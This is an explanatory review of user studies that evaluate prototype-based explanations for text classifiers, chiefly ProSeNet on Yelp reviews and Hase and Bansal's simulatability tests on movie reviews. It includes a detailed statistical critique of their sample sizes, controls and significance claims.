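# User studies of prototype explanations for propaganda detection and sentiment classification

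## How text prototype classifiers explain a decision, and how people are asked to judge them

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into categories. It might label a restaurant review positive or negative, or flag a sentence in a news article as propaganda. Most accurate classifiers are neural networks, which turn a text into long lists of numbers and process them through many layers of arithmetic. People can't tell from the resulting numbers why a text received its label, so researchers look for other ways to explain the label to users.

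A prototype classifier explains its decisions by example. It compares each new text with a limited set of reference points, called prototypes, and uses the comparisons to choose a label. The user sees training texts that represent the closest prototypes. In six papers published between 2019 and 2025, people judged or used these explanations, mostly for customer and film reviews and in one case for propaganda.

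### From a text to a class

Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019) introduced ProSeNet, the earliest of the six systems, in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*. ProSeNet's calculation is the easiest to follow by hand.

A text first goes through an encoder, a neural network that converts its words into a vector. A vector is a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. ProSeNet's encoder for reviews is an LSTM, a network that processes one word at a time and updates an internal state after each. The state after the last word is the vector. Some later systems use large pretrained language models such as BERT and BART as encoders. Training adjusts the encoder so that texts with the same label tend to be near each other. Nearness depends on the features that helped predict the labels, so two texts can be close even if they share almost no words.

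A prototype is another point in the same space, and training sets its position too. For a text with vector **e** and a prototype with vector **p**ᵢ, ProSeNet computes the similarity

aᵢ = exp(−‖**e** − **p**ᵢ‖²)

where ‖**e** − **p**ᵢ‖² is the squared straight-line distance between the two points. If the points coincide, the similarity is 1. It falls towards 0 as they move apart: a squared distance of 0.15 gives 0.86, and a squared distance of 0.69 gives 0.50.

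Each class has its own weight for every prototype. With k prototypes, the score of a class is

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

and the class with the highest score wins. To get probabilities, the program takes exp(z) for each class and divides it by the total over all classes, an operation known as softmax. Ming and colleagues allow no negative weights, so resemblance to a prototype can add to a class's score but never subtract from it. They also penalize large weights during training, which leaves fewer prototypes with a say in each decision, and they penalize prototypes that sit too close together, since near-duplicates would clutter the explanation.

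The worked example is a short restaurant review that praises the food, cleanliness, staff and atmosphere. The explanation lists three prototypes, each with its similarity to the review and its weight for the positive class.

| Training review shown for the prototype | Similarity | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent food, nice decor, amazing salmon, slightly high prices | 0.86 | 1.58 | 1.36 |
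| Great food, service and views; a favorite in the valley | 0.68 | 1.23 | 0.84 |
| Great food and service, unbelievable Vietnamese rolls | 0.50 | 2.82 | 1.41 |
| Sum | | | 3.61 |

The prediction is positive. The least similar of the three prototypes contributes the most because its weight is much larger, so a reader who looked only at the similarities would pick the wrong prototype as the main reason.

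Hong, Baek and Wang (2020), in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, used the same example to teach survey participants how ProSeNet works. They explained that the review is positive because the total is above zero. This shorthand works for two classes if support for the negative class is subtracted. In ProSeNet's own formula, each class has a score, summed from the prototypes that support it, and the positive score must be higher than the negative one. For a review whose writer liked the pizza but complained of very slow service, Ming and colleagues show two prototypes that support the negative class and together add 0.69 × 2.1 + 0.30 × 1.1 = 1.78 to its score.

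The three products in the table are probably not the whole calculation either. Scores of 3.61 for the positive class and 0 for the negative class would give a probability of about 0.97, but the printed prediction is 1.00. Prototypes that are not shown presumably account for the difference.

Other systems change some of these steps. *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) computes similarity as an inverted distance, then takes a weighted sum as before. ProtoTEx, the propaganda classifier developed by Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022), takes a weighted sum of the distances themselves. The prototype model in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) uses no sum. It scores each class by the text's similarity to the nearest prototype of that class, so a single prototype determines each class's score. ProtoryNet, from Hong and colleagues, matches each sentence to a prototype and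 passes the sequence of matches to another neural network, so a reader cannot redo its last step by hand.

### The text that stands in for a prototype

A prototype is a row of numbers, so ProSeNet links each one to a real text through a step called projection. At regular intervals during training, the program finds the training text whose vector is nearest to the prototype and sets the prototype equal to that vector. People can then read that text in place of the numbers.

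Ming and colleagues add a second step that shortens the review. The program drops words to find a shorter version whose vector is still close to the prototype. Their figures show the remaining words in capital letters. For the first prototype in the table, these include "EXCELLENT FOOD" and "WAS AMAZING", while the remark about prices is in lower case. A person who reads the full review therefore sees a complaint that the shortened prototype leaves out.

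Das and colleagues do not move the prototypes after training. They rank the training texts by distance from each prototype and use the nearest one to represent it in their user studies. Xie and colleagues also assign each prototype the nearest training text, but they require the text to belong to the prototype's class. The chosen text is near the prototype but may not coincide with it, and the display does not show the distance between them.

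Xie and colleagues list as a limitation that their method has to represent each prototype with nearby training texts, because the techniques for visualizing image prototypes do not carry over to language. They also point out that the explanation can be no clearer than the underlying language model. A user learns that two texts have a similarity of 0.86 but has to guess what makes them alike.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

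Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. An explanation can fail on either count.

An explanation can seem convincing without reflecting how the classifier made its decision. Suppose a classifier labels restaurant reviews positive if they end in an exclamation mark and ignores everything else. To explain each label, a display shows the training review that shares the most words of praise with the new one. A customer writes "Lovely soup and such kind staff!" The classifier labels this positive, and the display shows "Lovely food, kind waiters." Almost anyone would accept that as a good reason, but the praise played no part in the decision. Without the exclamation mark, the label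 would change, but the display would still show the same example.

In a real prototype network the link is closer than that, because the prototype behind the displayed text enters the calculation. But readers still have to work out for themselves why the two texts are similar, and they can easily get it wrong. If the encoder had placed two reviews close together because both end in exclamation marks, a reader would probably still assume they were matched because both praise the food.

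Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. People can rate explanations, match texts, make predictions and carry out tasks, and each of these measures something different.

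### Ratings, preferences, trust and confidence

The most direct way to judge an explanation is to ask people for a quality rating, which is a score on a numbered scale. Hase and Bansal used a scale from 1 to 7 and the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared ProtoTEx with their own system, ECO-Concept, in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*. They asked for separate ratings of consistency, clarity, relevance to the task and comprehensibility. A high rating means that people find the explanation plausible, in the sense that it seems sensible or revealing to them. Even Hase and Bansal's question, which is about the system's reasons, can only collect people's impressions of those reasons.

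A preference test asks people to choose between explanations, or between the models behind them. A high score usually means only that people like one better. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, designed a stricter version for explanations that highlight words. They trained two classifiers, one deliberately worse, and chose texts to which both gave the same label. People saw the words highlighted for each classifier and picked the more reasonable one. This question has a right answer, so a high score means that the explanations helped people spot the weaker model.

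Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the model. Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, note that researchers sometimes use self-reported trust as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. But people can trust a model highly whether or not that trust is warranted. Following the model when it is wrong is over-reliance, and a persuasive explanation can make it worse.

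Confidence is how sure people are of their own answers. Sun and colleagues collected it alongside predictions of the model's output. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni included it in the score, so that a correct answer earned a full point if the person was confident and half a point if not, and wrong answers lost the same amounts. Scoring confidence together with accuracy separates people who knew the answer from people who guessed it, which confidence alone cannot do.

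### Matching, intruders and error diagnosis

Ming and colleagues used a prototype matching task rather than asking people whether an explanation was interpretable, because they expected answers to that question to be subjective and vary from person to person. In the task, a person reads a text and picks the most similar of several prototypes. One option is the prototype that the model scored as most similar to the text, and the rest are chosen at random from the model's other prototypes. A high score means that people's judgments of similarity agree with the model's ranking, though not necessarily for the same reasons. The task does not involve the model's prediction.

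Intruder detection checks similarity within a group. Sun and colleagues showed people four cases and asked which one did not belong. A high score means that people can recognize something shared by the texts the model treats as alike, though it may not be the feature the model uses.

In error diagnosis, people see a wrong prediction with its explanation and say which part of the explanation caused the mistake. For example, if a model labels an angry review of a garage positive after matching one of its sentences to a cheerful prototype, the person should point to that match. Hong and colleagues settled the correct answers by discussion among themselves, so a high score means that people can find the part of an explanation that the researchers consider suspicious. They did not remove the suspect prototype and run the model again, which would have directly tested whether it caused the error.

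### Predicting the model

Simulatability is the degree to which people can predict a model's output. Unlike a rating, it can be measured objectively, because researchers can compare people's predictions with what the model did. Hase and Bansal modified two versions of the simulatability test from earlier work.

The first is forward prediction, also called forward simulation, in which a person gets an input and predicts the model's output. In the simplest design, the person also sees the explanation of that output. This can cause answer leakage, where the explanation gives away the output and the person can predict it without understanding the model. Prototype explanations are prone to this because the answer is obvious if every prototype shown is labeled "positive" or is plainly a glowing review. A high score may then mean only that the explanation points clearly to a class. Hase and Bansal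 avoided the problem by showing explanations for one set of texts and asking for predictions on another, so a high score in their design means that people learned something about the model that carries over to new texts.

The second version is counterfactual prediction. A person sees a text, the model's output for it and the explanation, and then predicts the model's output for an edited version of the text. For the restaurant review above, the edit might change the excellent food to barely edible food and leave the rest alone, and the person would predict whether the model still classifies the review as positive. The explanation is for the original text, so it does not contain the answer. A high score means that people can tell which changes affect the model's output. This is closer to knowing why the model gave its output, though people can also score well if the model happens to respond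 to the edit as any sensible reader would.

The same difficulty affects forward prediction. If a classifier is right nine times out of ten, a person who ignores the explanation and judges the text well will appear to predict the model well. Hase and Bansal therefore chose texts so that the model's correct and incorrect outputs were equally common. Xie and colleagues separately recorded how often people reproduced the model's output and how often they gave the true label.

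### Doing one's own task

When the aim is to help people with their own work, their answers are scored against the true label. Das and colleagues asked participants whether a sentence contained propaganda and scored the answers this way, regardless of what the model had predicted. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used a related task for texts on which their classifier was unsure. Participants saw evidence for and against the predicted class and had to name the true class.

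A high score here means that people do the task well with the explanation, and if they do better than they would without it, the explanation helped. Schlegel and colleagues call this usefulness, the value that an explanation adds to the bare prediction when someone has a decision to make. They distinguish it from plausibility, since someone may fully accept an explanation of why a claim is misleading and still share the claim on social media. An explanation can also be useful without giving any insight into the model. Five well-chosen examples of propaganda might teach a reader to recognize a sixth even if the classifier had never used them.

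## The ProSeNet study on matching restaurant reviews to prototypes

Ming and colleagues applied ProSeNet to several kinds of sequence, including heart recordings and proteins, but used Yelp reviews for their user study. They kept only reviews of fewer than 25 words. ProSeNet classified reviews as positive or negative with 95.5% accuracy, nearly as accurate as an ordinary LSTM without prototypes, at 95.6%. The network that people judged had 80 effective prototypes, those that kept enough weight after training to affect its decisions.

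The word limit makes the task easier for people as well as for the network. A review of 20 words usually makes one or two points, so a reader can quickly compare it with another. Hong and colleagues, whose own survey later used ProSeNet as the weaker comparison method, objected that long reviews often change direction partway through and are hard to match to any single example. In their collection of Yelp reviews, fewer than 9% were under 25 words. ProSeNet classified the longer reviews nearly as accurately as the short ones (93.1% against 94.3%), but these figures don't measure whether a person could still see why a long review resembled its prototype.

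### A question that can be scored

Ming and colleagues chose the matching task because they thought direct questions about interpretability would get "very subjective" answers. One person might call an explanation interpretable because it is short, another because they agree with the label, and averaging their ratings would hide the difference.

The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each question showed a review and four options: the model's top prototype, two random ones and "None of the above". They divided the 70 questions among four questionnaires. Each questionnaire got 20 responses, of which the researchers kept about 12.5 on average, so the results are based on roughly 875 individual answers.

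The researchers counted the option with the most votes as correct, without having an expert decide, and scored both the model and the individual workers against it. They excluded questions where "None of the above" got the most votes when they calculated accuracy.

How hard the task was depends on the two random options. In the sample question that Ming and colleagues print, all three prototypes are positive, so a worker has to look at what the reviews are about. If every question were like that, a worker who went by sentiment alone would be right a third of the time. But two prototypes picked at random from the whole set will often include a negative one. Suppose half of the 80 prototypes were positive and half negative, and the model's choice always had the same sentiment as the review. Both random options would then have the wrong sentiment in about a quarter of questions, and only one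 would in about half. A worker who went by sentiment alone and guessed among the remaining options would pick the model's prototype about 59% of the time.

### The first round

The workers' top choice matched the model's in 61.8% of the questions that counted. The average worker agreed with the top choice 66.7% of the time. "None of the above" made up 13.1%, presumably of individual answers, since no whole number of questions out of 70 gives that percentage.

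People agreed with each other only about two times in three, and the model was 4.9 points behind the average person. The true gap may be smaller, because two scoring choices favored the people. Each worker's own vote helped decide the majority they were scored against, while the model had no vote. The researchers also dropped workers who agreed with the majority less than half the time before calculating the human figure. If three workers agree with the majority 80%, 70% and 40% of the time, dropping the third raises their average from 63% to 75%.

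Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this kind of selection circular analysis. The researcher uses the data to decide what to keep, then measures the same thing in what remains. Dropping careless workers is reasonable, since some people on paid task sites click at random, but a few questions with obvious answers would have caught them without using the measured result to select workers.

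With 70 questions, the model's 61.8% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. It is well above the 33% expected from guessing among three prototypes, but the sample is too small to show a difference between the model and the average worker, or between the model and the 59% that sentiment alone might produce.

The 13.1% also needs some care because workers who chose a prototype were saying only that it was the best of three, which is weaker than saying it was a good match. Researchers who asked the stronger question about images got much lower figures. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) covers systems that match regions of a picture to prototypes. People judged whether the prototype and its matched region were close in concept for 1,984 pairs. For the best system, they said yes 43% of the time. Text may well be easier, but the ProSeNet workers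 never judged a match on its own.

### Editing the prototypes and testing again

ProSeNet is meant to be steerable as well as interpretable. A user who knows the subject but not the network can write, revise or delete prototypes. Ming and colleagues tried this out by changing 13 prototypes and removing 5 in response to the workers' answers. They relied on what they call their "subjective judgment" to decide how to act on the feedback, then ran the matching test again.

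| Measure | First round | Second round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's choice agrees with the majority | 61.8% | 68.2% | +6.4 points |
| Average worker agrees with the majority | 66.7% | 69.8% | +3.1 points |
| "None of the above" | 13.1% | 13.1% | 0 |

They write that the model's accuracy "increased significantly". They report no statistical test, so they may have meant only that the increase was large.

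A gain of 6.4 points is only between four and five questions out of 70. The number may be lower, because questions where "None of the above" got the most votes do not count. If the researchers pooled all four questionnaires, the printed percentages fit 42 matches out of 68 questions in the first round and 45 out of 66 in the second, a gain of three matches.

A rough margin of error for the difference, treating the rounds as separate samples of 70 questions, is

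1.96 × √(0.618 × 0.382 / 70 + 0.682 × 0.318 / 70) ≈ 0.16

or 16 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 22. If the edits had done nothing at all, a difference of at least 6.4 points in one direction or the other would still appear about 40% of the time.

That calculation assumes that each round used different reviews, but Ming and colleagues do not say whether this was so. If the rounds used the same reviews, the results could be compared question by question, which would be a more sensitive test. In the most favorable case, five questions went from a mismatch to a match and none went the other way. Even then, the usual two-sided test for paired results gives a p-value of 0.06, slightly above the conventional 0.05 threshold.

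When a dozen people vote on one question, they produce one verdict on one match. Adding voters makes that verdict more reliable but doesn't show how the model does on other reviews. Counting each of the 875 answers as a separate test of the model would shrink the margin of error to about 4.5 points, well below the 6.4-point rise, and make the rise look much stronger. Makin and Orban de Xivry list this error as inflating the units of analysis.

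The researchers would have needed about 870 questions in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of this size. The edits may well have helped, and a test of 70 questions could easily have missed the improvement. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of statistical power in language research, found that most designs for human evaluation had too few items or raters to detect small effects.

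### Other reasons for a higher score

Even if the increase was real, something other than better prototypes could have caused it. The average worker's agreement with the majority also rose, by 3.1 points, about half of the model's gain. The edited prototypes may have been clearer and so easier to agree on, the second set of questions may have been easier, or the second group of workers may have been more careful. If the edits gave reviews better matches, we might also expect fewer people to have rejected all the options, but that share did not change.

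The researchers could have added a control group by running the original prototypes a second time alongside the edited ones and randomly assigning workers to one or the other. Makin and Orban de Xivry advise treating conclusions as tentative when a before-and-after comparison has no such control.

The choice of the 18 prototypes also rested on little evidence. With 70 questions and 80 prototypes, the average prototype was the model's choice in less than one question and appeared between two and three times in total, counting its appearances as a random option. A prototype could easily do badly because one of the random alternatives happened to suit the review well. It would then probably do better on a second test even if nobody had changed it, an effect known as regression to the mean. Makin and Orban de Xivry give the example of nerve cells selected for low activity at the start of an experiment,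 whose activity tends to rise afterwards even when the data are pure noise.

A more basic problem is that the researchers edited the prototypes using answers from the same kind of test that they then used to measure the improvement. If they also reused the same reviews, they were partly correcting the model on questions whose answers they had already seen. New reviews would make the second round a fairer test, but it would still measure agreement with Mechanical Turk workers after edits designed to increase that agreement. The second score is a sensible check of whether steering works, but it is weaker evidence that the explanations are interpretable than the first score, which the researchers obtained before they had any feedback.

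### What agreement with the majority leaves open

The first-round result suggests that the model's measure of similarity often seems sensible to people. This was not guaranteed, since nobody trained the network to match human judgments of similarity. If workers had chosen the model's prototype no more often than the random ones, showing similar reviews would have been useless as an explanation.

The workers saw neither predictions nor weights, so their answers could not depend on either. If someone scrambled the weights that turn similarities into class scores, ProSeNet would classify glowing reviews as negative and angry ones as positive. The encoder and the prototypes would not change, so each review would still have the same most similar prototype, and the score would still be 61.8%. The score therefore can't show which prototypes were responsible for the predictions.

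Even in the working network, the prototype most similar to a review may not be the one that contributes most to the prediction, as in the earlier restaurant example. Ming and colleagues could have ranked the prototypes by similarity times weight and offered workers the top one. Workers would then have seen the prototype that contributed most to the prediction, but they would still have judged only whether it resembled the review.

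The similarities that ProSeNet displays are part of its calculation, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that calling a model interpretable by design is a claim that needs the same checking as any other explanation. For ProSeNet, the unchecked part is mostly inside the encoder. To test whether praise for the food links a review to its prototype, a researcher could rewrite only the praise and see whether the similarity falls.

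Another check is to remove a prototype and run the classifier again. The user-guided update was unintentionally similar to this. Users changed or removed 18 of the 80 prototypes, and Ming and colleagues report that people can refine the prototypes without loss of performance. So the network's overall accuracy does not seem to depend on having exactly the prototypes it first learned. Individual predictions might still depend on them heavily, or other prototypes might compensate when one is removed. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the displayed prototypes one at a time and record how each review's score changed.

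Few researchers have done this kind of work even in medicine, where the stakes are higher. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed prototype methods for medical images and examined 101 papers closely. Of these, 26 offered explanations based on example cases or parts of images, and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful.

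## The Hase and Bansal experiment on predicting a movie-review classifier

Hase and Bansal tested whether prototypes help people predict a classifier's output. The ProSeNet study could not measure this because its workers never saw a prediction. Hase and Bansal asked people to predict the output before and after seeing explanations, and they compared prototypes with four other kinds of explanation.

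### A classifier that uses the nearest prototype

The classifier labeled single-sentence excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative. Hase and Bansal first trained an ordinary network on 70% of a collection of 10,662 excerpts. For the prototype version, they replaced the network's last layer with 40 prototypes for each class, each equal to the vector of a training excerpt. If g(**x**) is the vector of a review **x**, the score of class c is

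f(**x**)_c = max exp(−‖g(**x**) − **p**ₖ‖²)

where the maximum runs over the 40 prototypes **p**ₖ of that class. The similarity formula is the same as ProSeNet's. If the nearest positive prototype has a similarity of 0.62 and the nearest negative one 0.55, the prediction is positive, and the other 78 prototypes make no difference.

The appendix also describes a final layer of weights that the formula leaves out. These weights start at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for the other class, and a training penalty pushes the negative weights towards zero. If some of the negative weights stayed well below zero, a prototype could also count against the opposite class.

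The prototype network classified 80.6% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 80.9% for the ordinary network. The difference is about six reviews in 2,100, so using prototypes barely reduced accuracy.

Hase and Bansal also scored the words in each review by omission. They replaced a word's vector with zeros, ran the network again and recorded how far the similarity to the prototype fell. If the similarity is 0.62 with the word "funny" and 0.50 without it, "funny" scores 0.12. These scores come from running the network, so they are evidence of why it matched the two texts. But because the method removes one word at a time, it can miss words that matter only in combination.

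Participants saw the score of the predicted class, the nearest prototype and up to six words whose scores passed a small threshold, though sometimes no word did. They did not see the nearest prototype of the other class, although the prediction depends on which of the two prototypes is closer.

Two of the other methods, LIME and Anchor, already existed. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the network's behavior around one review and lists five words with their weights. Anchor gives an if-then rule, such as "if the review contains this word, the prediction will probably be positive." Hase and Bansal created a third method, Decision Boundary, which changes a review word by word until the prediction flips. Their Composite method showed people all four kinds of explanation together.

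LIME, Anchor and Decision Boundary can explain any classifier, but the prototype network explains only its own predictions, so differences between the methods may partly reflect differences between the networks.

### The forward and counterfactual tests

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal randomly assigned each student to one explanation method and one dataset, either the movie reviews or a table of personal records from which a network predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They excluded two people who did badly on a screening test and one who finished implausibly fast. Ten people came back for a second test with a new method and dataset, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

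The forward test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with their true labels and the model's predictions.
2. They put the examples away and predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the model's output for the same new inputs a second time.

The counterfactual test had two rounds. In the first, participants saw a review, its true label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the review, in which a program had replaced up to five words with others used in similar contexts. They then predicted the model's output for the edited version. In the second round, they answered the same questions while also seeing an explanation of the original prediction.

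### Four controls

Hase and Bansal tested participants on different items from the ones explained to them, so that the explanations could not reveal the answers. The risk of this was greatest with LIME, whose explanations include an estimate of the model's output.

The second control was the round without explanations. People can learn something about a classifier from 16 labeled predictions alone, and this baseline separates that learning from the effect of the explanations.

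The baseline does not separate the effect of explanations from the effect of practice, because participants in the last round were also seeing the material for the second time. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), who adapted the forward test in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, acknowledged this problem but argued that the design still allows a fair comparison between methods, since practice affects them all. A group that repeated the test without getting explanations would have separated the two effects.

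The third control balanced the classifier's correct and incorrect predictions. In the forward test, someone who always gave the true label would score 50%, compared with about 81% on ordinary reviews. In the counterfactual test, half the edits changed the prediction, so repeating the original prediction would also score 50%.

Balancing the model's correct and incorrect predictions does not stop people from relying on their own reading of a review. In the forward test, participants predicted the model's output with an average accuracy of 69.7% before they saw any explanation. Even if they matched all of the model's correct predictions, they must also have matched at least 39% of its errors, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.39 ≈ 0.70. They may have learned to predict these errors from the examples, or they may have misclassified the same reviews themselves.

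Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found evidence that shared mistakes can be enough to produce high scores without explanations. They used language models in place of human participants and balanced the items in the same way. On several datasets, the models scored above 70% when given only the task and the names of the classes. Shared mistakes would not by themselves create a gain between rounds, because they raise the baseline too, but they leave less room for explanations to improve the score.

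The fourth control required participants to answer every question. An Anchor rule might apply to only one review in 20, and if participants could skip the other 19, the rule would look misleadingly good. These controls made the test stricter than the forward tests that Xie and colleagues and Sun and colleagues later ran, which didn't use all of them.

### What prototypes did for people's predictions

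Hase and Bansal grouped the responses in two ways, by dataset and by type of test. The table gives the results for prototypes. The "before" figures are averages over the participants for all five methods.

| Responses included | Number | Accuracy before | Change in points | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, both tests | 223 | 62.7% | +3.7 | −6.0 to +13.4 | 0.42 |
| Income records, both tests | 192 | 70.7% | +1.7 | −8.4 to +11.8 | 0.71 |
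| Forward test, both datasets | 223 | 69.7% | −2.6 | −12.2 to +7.0 | 0.57 |
| Counterfactual test, both datasets | 192 | 63.1% | +9.5 | +1.0 to +18.1 | 0.03 |

The 3.7-point gain on movie reviews is too uncertain to show whether prototypes helped. People did slightly worse in the forward test after seeing prototypes, but this change was also within the margin of error. They clearly improved only in the counterfactual test, where the gain was the largest of any method.

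That result combines movie reviews with income records. Hase and Bansal write that prototypes do "reliably well" on counterfactual tests in both domains, but their tables do not report the domains separately. If each domain supplied half the responses, a gain of 3 points on reviews and 16 on income records would produce about the same average. With half the data, the interval for reviews alone would be around 12 points either way, so even a true gain of 9.5 points would probably not have been distinguishable from zero.

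No participant answered more than 32 questions of each type in one test, so the 415 prototype responses came from at least seven tests and, judging by the totals for the other methods, at most ten. Hase and Bansal resampled both people and items when they calculated the intervals, so they did not treat each answer as independent evidence. But with three or four people in a condition, one unusually good or bad participant can still change the result a lot, and intervals calculated this way tend to be too narrow.

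### Twenty comparisons and two positive results

The tables contain 20 comparisons, four for each of the five methods. Two had p-values below 0.05: prototypes in the counterfactual test (0.032) and LIME on income records (0.014). If no explanation had any effect and the comparisons were independent, 64% of such experiments would have at least one p-value below 0.05, and 26% would have at least two. These percentages are only a guide, because both groupings use the same responses and so the comparisons are not independent.

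Researchers usually require stronger evidence when they make more comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0025 for all 20 and 0.01 for the five in the counterfactual test alone. The prototype result meets neither threshold. Hase and Bansal don't report a correction, but they do advise caution because the intervals are wide.

The evidence that prototypes did better than the other methods is also weak. Their counterfactual gain was 4.3 points larger than LIME's, with a margin of error of roughly 14 points. All five methods had positive changes in the counterfactual test, averaging 6 points, while the average change in the forward test was close to zero. Explanations of every kind may help when people can read them next to the question. Or people may do better when they compare the same two sentences a second time, in which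 case some of the prototypes' 9.5-point gain came from practice.

Some evidence suggests that prototypes do help. The second-largest counterfactual gain, 7.4 points, came from the Composite method, which included a prototype. Hase and Bansal also found that regression to the mean did not account for their main results. The counterfactual result is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but it is weak evidence that prototypes help people predict a movie-review classifier.

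Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them beside the input. Some participants in the forward test said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples.

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tried to reduce how much participants had to remember by giving a test question after every two training examples. Participants predicted whether a classifier would label a hotel review genuine or fake, with the influential words highlighted during training. None of the explanations clearly improved prediction, so forgetting is unlikely to be the whole reason for poor results in forward tests. Some explanations did help participants edit reviews to make the classifier less confident. People may learn a few useful facts about a classifier without being able to work out its overall decision.

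### Ratings that did not predict accuracy

Participants rated the explanations from 1 to 7. On movie reviews, LIME averaged 4.78, Composite 4.47, prototypes 4.45, and Anchor and Decision Boundary about 3.9. Ratings of prototypes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.08. On income records, prototypes had the lowest average of the five methods, at 4.20.

Hase and Bansal tested whether ratings measured usefulness by checking whether people predicted better when they rated an explanation highly. They used the second round of the counterfactual test, where participants rated an explanation and then predicted the output for the edited input. They fitted a logistic regression, which relates a measurement to the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, to 640 responses on movie reviews. The estimated change in accuracy when the rating rose from 4 to 5 was between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

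The interval includes zero, so the data neither establish nor rule out that higher ratings went with better predictions. At the upper end of the interval, each extra rating point would add 5.2 points of accuracy. Someone who gave a 7 would then be about 31 points more accurate than someone who gave a 1, which would make ratings very informative. At the lower end, the person who gave the 7 would be 17 points less accurate. To show that ratings are useless, the researchers would have needed an interval narrow enough to exclude any meaningful difference.

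Some people give higher ratings than others, so Hase and Bansal also adjusted for each person's average rating. The interval became wider and still included zero. They state that they have not ruled out an association.

Another difference between the two measures is that participants rated the explanation for the original review but predicted the classifier's output for the edited one. Someone could correctly see that the word "funny" made the classifier label a review positive and still not know what would happen if the edit changed a different word. A good explanation of one prediction may therefore deserve a high rating without helping people predict the next.

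Ratings and accuracy conflicted more clearly in later forward tests, though not for prototypes. In the study by Schoenegger and colleagues, 36 students predicted whether detectors would label a text as machine-written. They rated LIME the most useful of three explanation methods, but accuracy fell from 74.1% to 64.4% among the students who saw it (p = 0.006).

*Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas, 2023) repeated the four phases with 241 people and a program that picked out irrelevant Amazon reviews. Its three explanation methods changed accuracy by −3.4, −0.5 and +0.4 points. On average, people ranked the method that lowered accuracy by 3.4 points as the most useful, with explanations by the language model GPT-3 close behind. GPT-3 was given only the review and its label, so it could write plausible explanations but could not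 check whether they were faithful to the program.

### One edit that people predicted and one that they missed

In Hase and Bansal's success example, the model labeled the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive. Participants had to decide whether the label would change when the review was edited to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." The model labeled the edited version positive too.

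The nearest prototype was "Murders by Numbers isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget." The word scores marked "but" and "funny" as important for the match. Both reviews follow a criticism with something kinder, and the edit keeps that pattern and both words. A participant could reasonably conclude that the edited review would still be close to the prototype and therefore still positive.

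Three of six answers were correct before the explanations, and five of six were correct afterwards. The six include answers from both people who saw LIME and people who saw prototypes, so the example cannot show how much the prototype contributed. LIME supported the same answer as the prototype, with positive weights for "funny" and "moment".

People could also have predicted the label correctly for the wrong reason. The class score uses the nearest of the 40 prototypes, so an edited review can move away from the displayed prototype, end up nearest to another positive one and keep its label. A researcher could check this by finding which prototype was nearest after the edit.

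In the failure example, the model also labeled the original sentence positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The edit changed it to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events," and the prediction changed to negative. After the explanations, 7 of 13 answers were correct, and no method improved on its earlier score.

This time the prototype was a review that praised a director for working around the "sappier elements" of a screenplay and showing "remarkable assuredness for a first-timer." No word passed the threshold for importance. Readers had to guess whether the reviews matched because both mention sentiment, because both balance a weakness against a strength, or for a reason they could not see.

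The word scores were poorly suited to this edit because each score measures the effect of removing one word. The edit changed three words at once, and replacing "human" with "devoid" also added a new meaning. Since the prediction flipped, the edited review must have been closer to a negative prototype than to any positive one, but participants had seen no negative prototype for this review. Showing the nearest prototype from each class would at least have given them a negative example to compare with the edited review.

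Hase and Bansal accept that their edited reviews are often unnatural, with phrases such as "vibrant with devoid events." They argue that a model will still produce an output for such reviews, and that people who understand the model should be able to predict it. But using these inputs makes the test partly about how a network handles odd wording, which someone choosing a film would rarely need to know.

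The choice of edits can affect the result. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had people and language models predict a model's answers to follow-up questions. That model's explanations of its own answers improved both groups' predictions, but for the language models, the size of the gain depended strongly on how the researchers had written the follow-up questions.

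### Later uses of the design

Researchers have since used versions of the test for several other kinds of explanation. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human participants with language models to compare many methods cheaply. It left explanations out of the final phase so that they would not reveal the answers.

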